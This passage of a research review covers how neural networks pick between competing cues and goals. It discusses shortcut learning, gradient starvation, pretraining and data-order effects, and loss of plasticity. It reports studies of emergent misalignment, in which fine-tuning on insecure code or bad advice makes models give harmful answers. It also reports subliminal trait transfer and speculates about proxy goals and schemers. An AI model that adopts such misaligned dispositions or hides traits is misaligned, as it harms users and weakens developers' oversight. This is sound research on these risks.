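They also derive a rule for when the less predictive cue has more influence. Let a be a cue's factor and μ its average distance from zero in standard deviations, so a larger μ means a more predictive cue. In an idealised, very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the cue with the larger a × μ has more influence. A 90% predictive cue has μ = 1.28 and an 85% predictive one has μ = 1.04, so the 85% cue has more influence if its factor is more than 1.24 times as large as the 90% cue's. For a 70% cue, the factor must be more than 2.4 times as large as the 90% cue's, and for a 60% cue, about 5 times. The derivation uses several approximations and predicts only which cue has more influence, not how much more.

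The same tradeoff appears in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to tell land birds from water birds, using images in which the type of bird was 99% predictive and the background was less so. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background or taking the colour out of the background reduced the problem, which is good evidence that availability was partly responsible. However, availability and predictiveness can be hard to separate in practice, because a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the true label, according to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026).

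### How an early cue blocks a later one

A network that learns the easier of two useful cues may not go on to learn the harder one, because the gradient depends on the remaining error. Once the easy cue has removed most of the error, little gradient is left for learning the other. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this effect.

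A small calculation shows how strong it can be. Suppose both cues always point to the right answer. The easy cue needs one weight, w, and adds 3w to the network's score for that answer. The hard cue needs two parts, u and v, and adds their product uv, so neither part helps without the other. The probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(3w + uv))

With the usual classification loss and a learning rate of 0.01, each training step adds 0.03p to w, 0.01vp to u and 0.01up to v. If w starts at 0 and u and v both start at 0.01, training goes as follows.

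| Steps | p, with both cues | Hard cue's score, with both cues | Hard cue's score, trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 11% | 0.00016 | 0.00027 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.00027 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.11% | 0.00045 | 6.9 |

After 1,000 steps, the hard cue's score is about 4,000 times smaller than it would be without the easy cue. The architecture and the loss allow the score to reach 1, but that would take around 10^19 steps, more than any real training run.

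If the easy cue points the wrong way in 2% of the examples, its weight stops growing when p is about 2% on the ordinary examples and 98% on the misleading ones. The average of p then stays near 4% instead of shrinking towards zero, and the hard cue reaches a score of 1 after roughly 12,000 steps. This may partly explain why moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels made such a difference.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, prove a version of the effect for very wide networks with two interacting features of different strength. The trained network responds less to the weaker feature when the stronger one is made even stronger. They also trained a network to separate two crescents of points, which normally requires a curved boundary. When they moved the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position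 and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of improving generalisation did not help, but with a penalty on large output scores the network learned a curved boundary. This supports their explanation, because the penalty stops the network from becoming very confident from one feature alone.

Networks can learn the hard feature when training requires it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs, so that getting one right did not change the error on the other. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The networks learned both with perfect accuracy on new examples.

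Even so, the easy feature accounted for much more of the networks' internal activity. Along the two directions in which that activity varied most, the activity split into two groups according to the easy feature, and the hard feature was barely visible. Training the networks on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Someone who looks only at the strongest signals inside a network could therefore miss a rule that the network follows without error.

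### The order in which networks learn

An early cue blocks later ones only if it removes nearly all the error. Otherwise, networks usually go on to learn more complex patterns. Belrose, Pope and colleagues studied this progression in image classifiers (*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, 2024). The simplest statistics of a class of images are the average value of each pixel, followed by how pairs of pixels vary together. More complex statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

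Researchers edited images of one class so that the distribution of values at each pixel matched another class. A photograph of a dog edited to match goldfish still looks to a person like a dog, with slightly reddish fur. Between about 16 and 4,000 training steps, networks tended to assign the edited images to the class whose pixel values those images matched. This tendency was strongest at around 500 steps and later disappeared. Early in training, networks were also good at classifying artificial images that matched only the simple statistics of each class, but they then got worse at it.

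For text, the matching statistics are the frequencies of single words and short sequences. The Pythia language models first got better and then worse at predicting artificial text that reproduced only those frequencies. Late in training they improved again, because they had learned to infer the pattern from the preceding text. So an early behaviour can fade when it is no longer sufficient and return later through a different mechanism.

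Sometimes a network fails to learn a complex pattern only because training ends too soon. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) tested this with parity, a harder version of the odd-or-even feature. The network receives a string of bits and must predict whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd number of 1s. With 18 bits there are 48,620 possible halves, and knowing eight of the nine relevant bits is no better for predicting the answer than knowing none.

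A transformer trained for 10,000 steps on 80,000 examples got 50.6% of those examples right, about what guessing would give. With ten times as many steps, it reached 100% on both training and new examples. With 8,000 examples and the original 10,000 steps, it did better than with 80,000, because repeating a smaller set of examples made learning faster.

These runs had only one cue, so they don't show one cue blocking another. Paren also trained networks on one perfectly predictive parity and five shorter ones that were each 60% predictive. With 8,000 examples, both transformers and simpler networks usually failed to use the perfect cue once it was 10 bits long. With unlimited fresh examples, the simpler networks improved, but the transformers often got worse. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the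 effect of architecture. In another experiment, with two competing parities of up to 12 bits, both kinds of network always learned to use the better cue when they had at least 80,000 examples. More data and training can overcome a preference for the easier cue, as long as the better cue is more accurate on the training data.

### When the cue identifies a goal

In CoinRun and similar games, an agent has to recognise what it is supposed to reach, so the cue it uses can determine its goal. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined a maze task from Langosco and colleagues' study. Agents learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They generally went to the gem, which suggested that they had learned to look for yellow things rather than lines.

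Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze, trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, and tested each on 1,000 new levels. An agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem.

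A change from red to green should not turn a preference for colour into one for shape. The explanation is that the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green one. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green channel can see a green line against a black background, but not a red one. Tests in which agents chose between a red line and a green line supported this, with roughly half the agents preferring each. Agents' preferences in that test explained 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

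The agents therefore had a consistent goal in most cases, but neither "yellow things" nor "lines" described it well. Chance largely determined which channel an agent used, since both worked equally well. Of another 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line.

Gradient starvation may explain why proxies like these persist. An agent that reaches the yellow line every time by following the green channel gets almost no signal to learn about shape. Training methods that concentrate on the levels where an agent falls furthest short should keep some of that signal, because those are the levels where the proxy fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that such methods made agents more likely to learn the intended goal, although they didn't always succeed.

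The same mechanism could apply to larger models, since it depends on how much error remains and not on what the network is learning. If so, it favours whichever training-compatible goal first produces good behaviour. That could be a proxy that keeps the intended goal from developing, or equally an honest disposition that keeps the model from becoming a schemer. It would then matter more whether proxies or an understanding of the intended goal come first, which Hubinger and Wheaton disagree about.

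The rankings of particular cues carry over much less well. Colour is easier to use than shape, but we can't infer from this whether "do what the user wants" is easier for a language model to adopt than "get the user's approval". A language model has learned both ideas before fine-tuning begins, so how available each one is depends on pretraining. A goal also has to guide choices among actions and their consequences, while a cue in the image experiments only has to determine a label.

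## How do pretraining and model size change what fine-tuning selects?

The networks that chose colour over shape started from random parameters. Fine-tuning a language model into an assistant starts from parameters that already predict text well, so many concepts are already available to the model. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from a network trained from scratch.

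The earlier calculation on gradient starvation shows one way this could happen. The hard cue's two parts, u and v, both started at 0.01, and its score was only 0.00027 after 1,000 steps. If pretraining has already built half of the hard cue, so that u starts at 3, the same data and learning rate bring its score to about 2.7 after 1,000 steps, slightly more than the easy cue's 2.5. Fine-tuning then only has to connect an existing concept to the answer, which is much quicker than building one.

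### Having a feature and using it

Fine-tuning may not use a helpful feature even if the pretrained model already has it. Most of the BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned followed the word-overlap shortcut. Yet Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) point out in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that a simple readout of BERT's internal activity identifies who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy. The training data also gave some reason to use that information, since 10% of the examples with word overlap contradicted the shortcut.

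Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how much pretraining a model needs before it favours grammatical features over superficial ones. They pretrained three models of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on each of four amounts of text: 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

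Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned all 13 models on 20 tasks, each with two cues that predicted the label perfectly. In one task, every training sentence whose main verb ended in "ing" also contained the word "the", and no other training sentence did. The test sentences had one property or the other but not both. They also ran controls to check whether each model could learn each cue alone. Nearly all could, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did badly on two of the four grammatical features. They excluded cases where a model failed the control.

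When no training examples separated the two cues, only the publicly released RoBERTa consistently preferred the grammatical cue, though it still often used the superficial one. The researchers then replaced up to 1% of the training data with sentences that fitted only the grammatical cue.

| Words of pretraining | Share of separating examples at which grammar begins to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | not reached at 1% |
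| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already under way at 0% |

The models could therefore represent most of the grammatical features long before they favoured them. The preference also depended on which two cues competed. Most models ignored sentence length even without separating examples, but strongly favoured a cue based on capital letters. When that cue competed with irregular past-tense verbs, the public RoBERTa needed 10 separating examples in 10,000 to follow the verbs reliably, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

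The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words is harder to interpret than the earlier ones. The smaller datasets contained only Wikipedia articles and books, while the public RoBERTa was also trained on news and other web text, so the kind of text may have mattered as well as the amount.

### Predicting which feature wins

A model can learn to recover two features accurately but need more data for one than the other. Lovering and colleagues measured this difference with *minimum description length*, the number of bits it takes to send a feature's labels to someone who already has the model's representations. They train a classifier on successively larger portions of the data and use it to predict the labels in the next portion. The worse its predictions, the more bits it takes to send the labels. A feature therefore has a short description if the classifier learns to predict it accurately from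 little data.

They first trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the intended rule was whether the sequence contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the intended rule was whether the first and last numbers matched, which has a description about 1,000 times longer than the shortcut's, the network kept relying on the shortcut even when a large share of the data contradicted it.

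They repeated the experiment with pretrained language models, using 20 pairs of a grammatical rule and a shortcut. For each pair, they found the smallest share of examples contradicting the shortcut at which the model followed the rule almost perfectly. The easier the rule was to extract compared with the shortcut, the fewer contradicting examples the model needed. The rank correlation, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the rule was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models could follow it even though the training data did not favor it over the shortcut.

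Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature. Their measure also closely resembles the fine-tuning whose outcome it predicts, because training the classifier adjusts all of the pretrained model's parameters. In effect, they measure how long the model takes to learn each feature alone and use those times to predict which one it will use when both are present.

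The same approach could test claims about rival goals. Wheaton expects fine-tuning to select the intended goal partly because pretraining has already supplied concepts such as following instructions. These results suggest that the intended concept must also be easier to use than its rivals. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model for each goal, using data that fits only that goal, and compare how quickly the copies learn. This would work only if the goals lead to different behaviour on some available data.

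### From bad code to bad behaviour

If pretraining makes concepts easy to use, it does so for undesirable concepts too. Emergent misalignment may be an example. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them on code with security holes. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. The effect did not arise with secure code, or with insecure code framed as educational, so the apparent purpose of the code must have mattered as well as the code itself.

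Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect more cleanly in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, using narrowly harmful data such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about sports. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work. The researchers also needed only a *rank-1 adapter*, a very small addition to the network that leaves its original parameters unchanged. For a square block of 25 million parameters, such an adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers. A change this small is more likely to redirect abilities the model already has than to build new ones.

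The data fit at least two rules, "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice". The narrow rule needs an extra condition to limit it to medicine, and if every training example is about medicine, that condition doesn't reduce the loss. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, according to measures of efficiency and stability. Both properties matter in the theories of inductive bias discussed earlier. An efficient solution lowers the loss a lot for a small movement of the parameters, so gradient descent finds it quickly. A stable solution tolerates small disturbances, so it tends to have a larger local volume.

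Zhang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. In most cases, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. They searched for a better-aligned solution and didn't find one, but they tried only one model and one dataset, so another method might still reach a narrow solution.

Some of the misbehaviour could also come from forgetting, since fine-tuning on new data, harmful or not, can weaken what a model learned in safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using the highest-voted answers in one dataset and the lowest-voted in another. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-voted answers caused more. Forgetting could explain why even the highest-voted answers had an effect. It doesn't easily explain why Betley and colleagues saw the effect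 with insecure code but not secure code.

### How far the misbehaviour spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which prompts would get misaligned answers after fine-tuning, based on the models before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models from several families, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, on insecure code or bad advice. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. Another model then scored the fine-tuned model's answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil).

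Prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. In these experiments, fine-tuning thus produced something between the narrow rule and a fully general one, because the misbehaviour faded with distance from the training data. The original model's representations determined which prompts were close.

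Predictions for a single prompt would probably be less accurate than the figure of −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer with the best correlation. The scores also had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human ratings. With the advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, which may explain part of the pattern, but this did not happen with insecure code. Using a different method, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that activity before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions.

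The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as either advice or code, and found that the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. This would make sense if the code format makes the training data less similar to the ordinary questions in the test.

Their results also cast doubt on the idea of one general solution. Researchers can extract a *direction* from a misaligned model, a pattern of internal activity they can add or remove to change its behaviour. Earlier work had found nearly the same direction in models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. In one model, Li and colleagues found that the directions for medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those for medical advice and insecure code were not (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned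 answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%.

A popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model adopts an evil character it learned about in pretraining. If so, it should behave much like a model instructed to be evil. But in models instructed to be evil, Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship between harmfulness and distance from the training data, with correlations ranging from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. This counts against a complete switch of character, but a partial or context-dependent one remains possible.

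Other work from 2026 shows how much the results depend on measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tests eight behaviours separately and finds that models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in very different ways, so two models with the same rate may have learned different things. In *An Emergent Mirage*, 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to correct a misaligned model and protect it against more bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the corrected model again.

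### A trait hidden in unrelated data

In the experiments described so far, the fine-tuning data at least resembled the behaviour that spread. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. The data come from another model that has the trait, and the trait passes on only if the two models share a starting point. Zhang and colleagues used human-written chemistry answers partly to avoid this effect, since data written by language models might carry hidden traits.

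A toy example shows why the starting point could matter. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. Its answer to a question about numbers is a + b, while b alone determines an unrelated trait. A teacher and a student both start with a = 1 and b = 1. Further training then raises the teacher's b to 1.2, so the teacher answers 2.2 and the student 2.0. If the student learns to match the teacher's answer, gradient descent raises both of its parameters equally, to 1.1. The student has acquired half of the change in the trait, although the data contained only answers about numbers.

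Now suppose the student starts with a = 2 and b = 1, so its answer is 3.0. To match the teacher's 2.2, gradient descent lowers both parameters by 0.4. The student's b falls to 0.6, which is further from the teacher's b than before. The data are the same in both cases, and only the starting point differs.

The argument extends to larger networks when the changes are small. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters from the shared starting point, and let J be the matrix that converts small parameter changes into changes in the answers. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference between the two models' answers moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which can't be negative, so the step never moves the student against the teacher's change overall, whatever the training questions are. The step could still fail to transfer a particular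 trait, because that trait may depend on only some of the parameters.

### More text or more parameters?

Larger language models are often pretrained on more text too, so comparisons between models can confuse the effects of size and pretraining. Warstadt and colleagues' experiment mostly separates them. Their models pretrained on at least 10 million words all had 125 million parameters, so size can't explain why those with more pretraining relied more on grammar. The models pretrained on 1 million words had only 45 million parameters, so their stronger bias toward superficial cues could come from either their smaller size or their shorter pretraining text.

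Experiments that train networks of different sizes from scratch don't show that larger networks reliably learn the intended rule. Some of Zhao and colleagues' larger transformers consistently applied the wrong grammar rule, and Hermann and colleagues' deeper networks relied more on the easier but less predictive cue. Neither result shows how size affects which rule a network learns once pretraining has made the relevant concepts available.

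The training objective, like the number of parameters and the amount of training text, can change which rule a network learns. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) discusses two studies of question formation that used the same training data. In the earlier study, recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer) learned a rule based on word order. In the later one, a different, more realistic objective led language models to learn the correct rule, which is based on grammatical structure.

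The evidence on how model size affects emergent misalignment is indirect. In the original study, the effect was strongest in large models, but the models also differed in their training. Turner and colleagues later produced it in models with only 0.5 billion parameters by using better datasets, so a large model isn't necessary. A controlled test would pretrain models of several sizes on the same text, then fine-tune them on the same ambiguous data. The Pythia models would suit this test because all sizes were pretrained on the same text in the same order.

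## Does the order of training data matter?

Two training runs can use exactly the same data and still end with different parameters, because SGD computes each step from wherever the previous step left the network. The smallest example has two steps, one on data source A and one on source B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the starting parameters θ₀. Let H_A and H_B be their matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move. With a step size of η:

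1. The step on A leads to θ₀ − ηg_A, where the gradient for B is approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A.
2. A then B therefore ends at θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A. By the same reasoning, B then A ends at θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B.
3. Subtracting the second from the first gives θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

The terms in η cancel, so for small steps the effect of order is much smaller than the steps themselves.

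Suppose A's loss is ½(θ − 1)² and B's is ½(θ + 1)², with θ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1. At θ₀, the gradients are −1 and 1, and both second derivatives are 1. The step on A moves θ to 0.1, where B's gradient is 1.1, so the step on B moves it to −0.01. The reverse order ends at 0.01. The formula gives the exact difference, 0.01 × (−1 − 1) = −0.02. Each run ends slightly closer to the minimum of the loss it used last.

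Further training can erase this gap. If both runs continue on an equal mixture of A and B, the average loss has a single minimum at 0, and each step shrinks θ by 10%. After 50 steps, the gap has fallen from 0.02 to about 0.0001. But if the later loss is ¼(θ² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1, the two runs start on opposite sides of the local maximum at 0, and 100 more steps take one to −1 and the other to 1. Order therefore has a lasting effect only if the loss has several minima or training stops early. Large networks have many minima, and where these form a connected valley, there is no gradient along its floor to bring the two runs back together.

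### Traces of order in language models

Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, tested whether this difference is detectable in four language models with one to eight billion parameters. He trained each model with one SGD step on each of two kinds of text, such as code and news, once in each order. He then computed the direction H_B g_A − H_A g_B and used it to identify which order had produced each network. This was correct in 66 of 72 cases, compared with half expected by chance. The method needs the original model, both kinds of text and both finished networks. With only one finished network, it was correct 77.8% of the time for one model and no better than chance for the other three.

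The trace faded quickly. In one of the models, Sweeney gave both networks the same further updates on a third kind of text and measured how much of their difference still lay along the original direction. Among runs where the trace was initially present, the median share was 27% after four updates, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. The networks may still have differed in other directions, which this did not measure.

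The difference in behaviour was also tiny. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss on new text differed between the two orders by more than 0.0001 nats in only 28 of 90 trials. The difference affected some tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols) much more than others. For code and legal text, nine of the 20 most affected tokens were digits. When Sweeney reduced the training weight of the ten tokens most responsible for the gap in a larger model, the gap shrank by a median of 32%. Doing the same to ten equally common but unaffected tokens barely changed the gap.

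These tests used plain SGD. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, so the same data are combined with different averages when their order changes. According to earlier work that Sweeney cites, this makes the effect of order proportional to η instead of η². With a step size of η = 0.001, η is 1,000 times larger than η², so the formula for plain SGD may greatly underestimate the effect in models trained with Adam.

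Longer training can leave a more durable trace of the order of the data. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about famous people, but they replaced the names with random aliases so that the model could not recognise the people from pretraining. A simple readout of the model's internal activity could distinguish people in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people the readout had not been trained on. When the model trained on one set again at the end, that set moved to the "most recent" position.

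Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model for 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together. The readout's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. They suggest that gradient descent creates no pressure to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task, as in the valley example. After extra fine-tuning, the model itself could name the training stage of an alias with about 80% accuracy. A model might therefore be able to distinguish facts that developers inserted recently from older ones, which could matter for attempts to edit its beliefs. But the experiment doesn't show that models use this information without being trained to.

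### Early deficits that later training does not repair

The best-known evidence that the order of training data has lasting effects comes from image classifiers. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network on blurred images, then on the sharp originals for 160 more passes. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never caught up with one trained only on sharp images, and its error rate could be three times as high. They called this a *critical period*, by analogy with animals. Kittens that have one eye covered early in life can permanently lose vision in it, while covering the eye later does much less harm.

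To find when the network was most sensitive, they blurred the images for only 40 passes, starting at different points in training. Blurring did the most damage during the early phase of rapid learning, and little or none late in training. The effect also appeared with other architectures, with Adam and with a constant step size, and it was larger in deeper networks.

Not every early deficit had this effect. Networks first trained on upside-down images, or on images with shuffled labels, soon recovered. Pure noise did less lasting harm than blurred images, although it contains less information. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about natural images from noise, but learns from blurred images that natural images have no fine detail. They also measured how strongly the network's output depended on the connections in each layer. This dependence rose early in training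 and then fell. If the blur was removed only after the fall, the balance between layers hardly changed, and the network kept relying on its last layers.

It is unclear whether a proxy goal learned early would have lasting effects, as training on blurred images did, or be replaced as easily as shuffled labels were. Later training might easily replace a goal that is a thin layer on top of the model's knowledge, but replacing it could be much harder if many of the model's other features have developed around it.

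One cause of critical periods is competition between parts of a network. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), a network received the left and right halves of each image through separate pathways. Blurring the right half early in training permanently reduced the network's use of it, although both halves later contained useful information.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced this competition in networks that only multiply matrices, whose training they could describe with equations. Each network added the outputs of two pathways that received the same input. When the researchers blocked one pathway from learning at the start of training, the other learned every feature of the task. By the time the blocked pathway could learn again, no error was left for it to reduce,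 which is the mechanism behind gradient starvation. Blocking a pathway midway through training affected only the features that the network had not yet learned, and blocking it late had almost no effect.

In all these cases, the complete network ended up computing the same function. The order of events changed only which pathway computed it, so a test of behaviour would have shown no difference.

A second experiment shows when early training also changes the function a network learns. Kleinman and colleagues trained networks to fill in missing entries in a table of 10,000 numbers generated from five underlying patterns. Some of the networks had first trained on a more complicated table with ten patterns. When 2,000 entries were visible, long training on the ten-pattern table made a three-layer network worse at filling in the five-pattern one. When 4,000 were visible, the network found the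 correct five-pattern solution regardless of its earlier training. Starting with a simpler table did no harm, and the order of training had no effect on a single-layer network.

Early training thus mattered only while the later data allowed more than one solution. Extra levels of the original CoinRun would not remove its influence, because both goals fit those levels.

### Networks that become harder to teach

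Early training can also reduce a network's general ability to learn. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes this problem from the competition between pathways, in which researchers deliberately held back one part of a network.

A simple case is *warm-starting*, where developers continue training an existing network when new data arrive instead of starting again. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on a random half of its data until it stopped improving, then on all of the data. It reached 51.7% accuracy on new images, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on all the data from the start, though both fitted the training data equally well. With the Adam optimizer, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. Even a few passes through the first half lowered accuracy somewhat.

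The two halves contained the same kind of images, so the damage can't come from the network learning something false from the first half. But the warm-started network also trained longer in total and saw the first half more often, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order. On photographs of house numbers, warm-starting with Adam made almost no difference (93.5% against 93.6%).

Ash and Adams also tested logistic regression, whose loss has no separate valleys. Warm-starting hardly affected it, as the calculation with a single minimum predicts. For the larger networks, some combinations of step size and batch size removed the damage, but only when the final parameters were barely correlated with those from the first phase. These networks had in effect started again and took as long to train as new ones.

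A simpler remedy was to shrink all the parameters towards zero and add a little random noise before the second phase. This closed most or all of the gap while keeping much of what the network had learned. In the simplest ReLU networks, shrinking the parameters changes how confident the network is, but not which answer it gives. The remedy's success therefore suggests that a network can keep its existing answers and still become easier to train.

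*Loss of plasticity* means that a network improves less on new data for the same amount of further training. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for it in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The researchers trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

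At first, more training on the other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually each model began to learn it more slowly. The smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters held out until the seventh. From these results they estimate that the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins is

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore lasts only about 6.7 times as long. The formula puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and 9 trillion for seven billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this agrees with work by Springer and colleagues (2025), who found that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, but saw no consistent effect at that point in models with seven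 billion.

The three smallest models tested also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so switching languages was not the only cause. The effects were small. Differences in how much each language helped with Vietnamese often hid them, and the largest model's learning curve improved by just over 1.5% at best. The extrapolation to larger models is uncertain because several points lie well away from the fitted line.

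A model that has lost some plasticity may still be a better starting point than a new one. In *FIRE* (2026), the advantage of continuing from an existing language model shrank as its first phase of training grew longer, but resetting all its parameters still gave worse results. This shrinking advantage resembles *ossification*, in which pretraining makes a model adapt less well to plentiful new data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues used the term in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), where they pretrained models on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on Python code.

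Pretraining helped a lot when there was little code to train on. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of code, it helped about as much as adding 1,000 times that amount of code. When code was plentiful, the smallest pretrained models did worse than models of the same size trained only on code, and they never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the amount beyond which more code barely helps. Hernandez and colleagues caution that better settings might have fixed this and that large models might behave differently. *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) found a similar reversal outside language, with pretrained models falling behind on one dataset of molecules beyond about 40,000 examples.

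If these effects extend to goals, they don't favour any particular goal. A network that has become harder to teach would be slower to lose whatever goal it had, good or bad.

### Sorting the pretraining data

A *curriculum* is a deliberately chosen order of training data, often from easy examples to hard ones. Elgaar and Amiri pretrained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens and found that the models went through the same broad phases of training under different orders. They used the same text samples for each order, either shuffled randomly or sorted by the age at which people usually learn the words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs.

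The order changed how long the models spent in each phase. Models trained on text sorted by word frequency spent longer in the second of five phases, while those trained on the other two curricula spent longer in the third. The evidence for shared phases is limited because Elgaar and Amiri identified them using only their smallest models, which have 14 million parameters.

At the end of training, the order made little difference on most grammar tests but a large difference on a few. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average across model sizes. This gain came mostly from the smallest models and had disappeared at 410 million parameters, where differences in training stability had also become small. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points. Sorting by age had no consistent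 effect.

Putting the text with the most varied verbs last gave an advantage, and reversing the order removed much of that advantage. However, sorting by these measures also sorts the text by source. The word-frequency curriculum, for example, placed more computer code early and more general web pages late, so the differences may have little to do with easy and hard words. Only the two smallest model sizes had runs with several random seeds, so it is harder to tell how much of a difference on any single test was due to chance.

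### Small effects on averages, and no measurement of goals

In language models, reordering the same training data usually has little effect on average performance, and curricula had less effect on larger models in the range of sizes tested. Averages can hide larger effects on individual rules, as with McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned copies of BERT. Those runs, however, differed in the output layer's starting weights as well as in the order of the examples. Sweeney cites other work on BERT in which data order accounted for a substantial part of the variation between runs.

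Order therefore probably matters most when the training data fit several rules, as they do when rival goals are training-compatible. But these language-model studies measure loss, accuracy, speed of learning or how recently a model learned a fact, not goals or values. The closest evidence comes from Brown and Young's maze agents, whose preferences from one stage of reinforcement learning persisted through the next.

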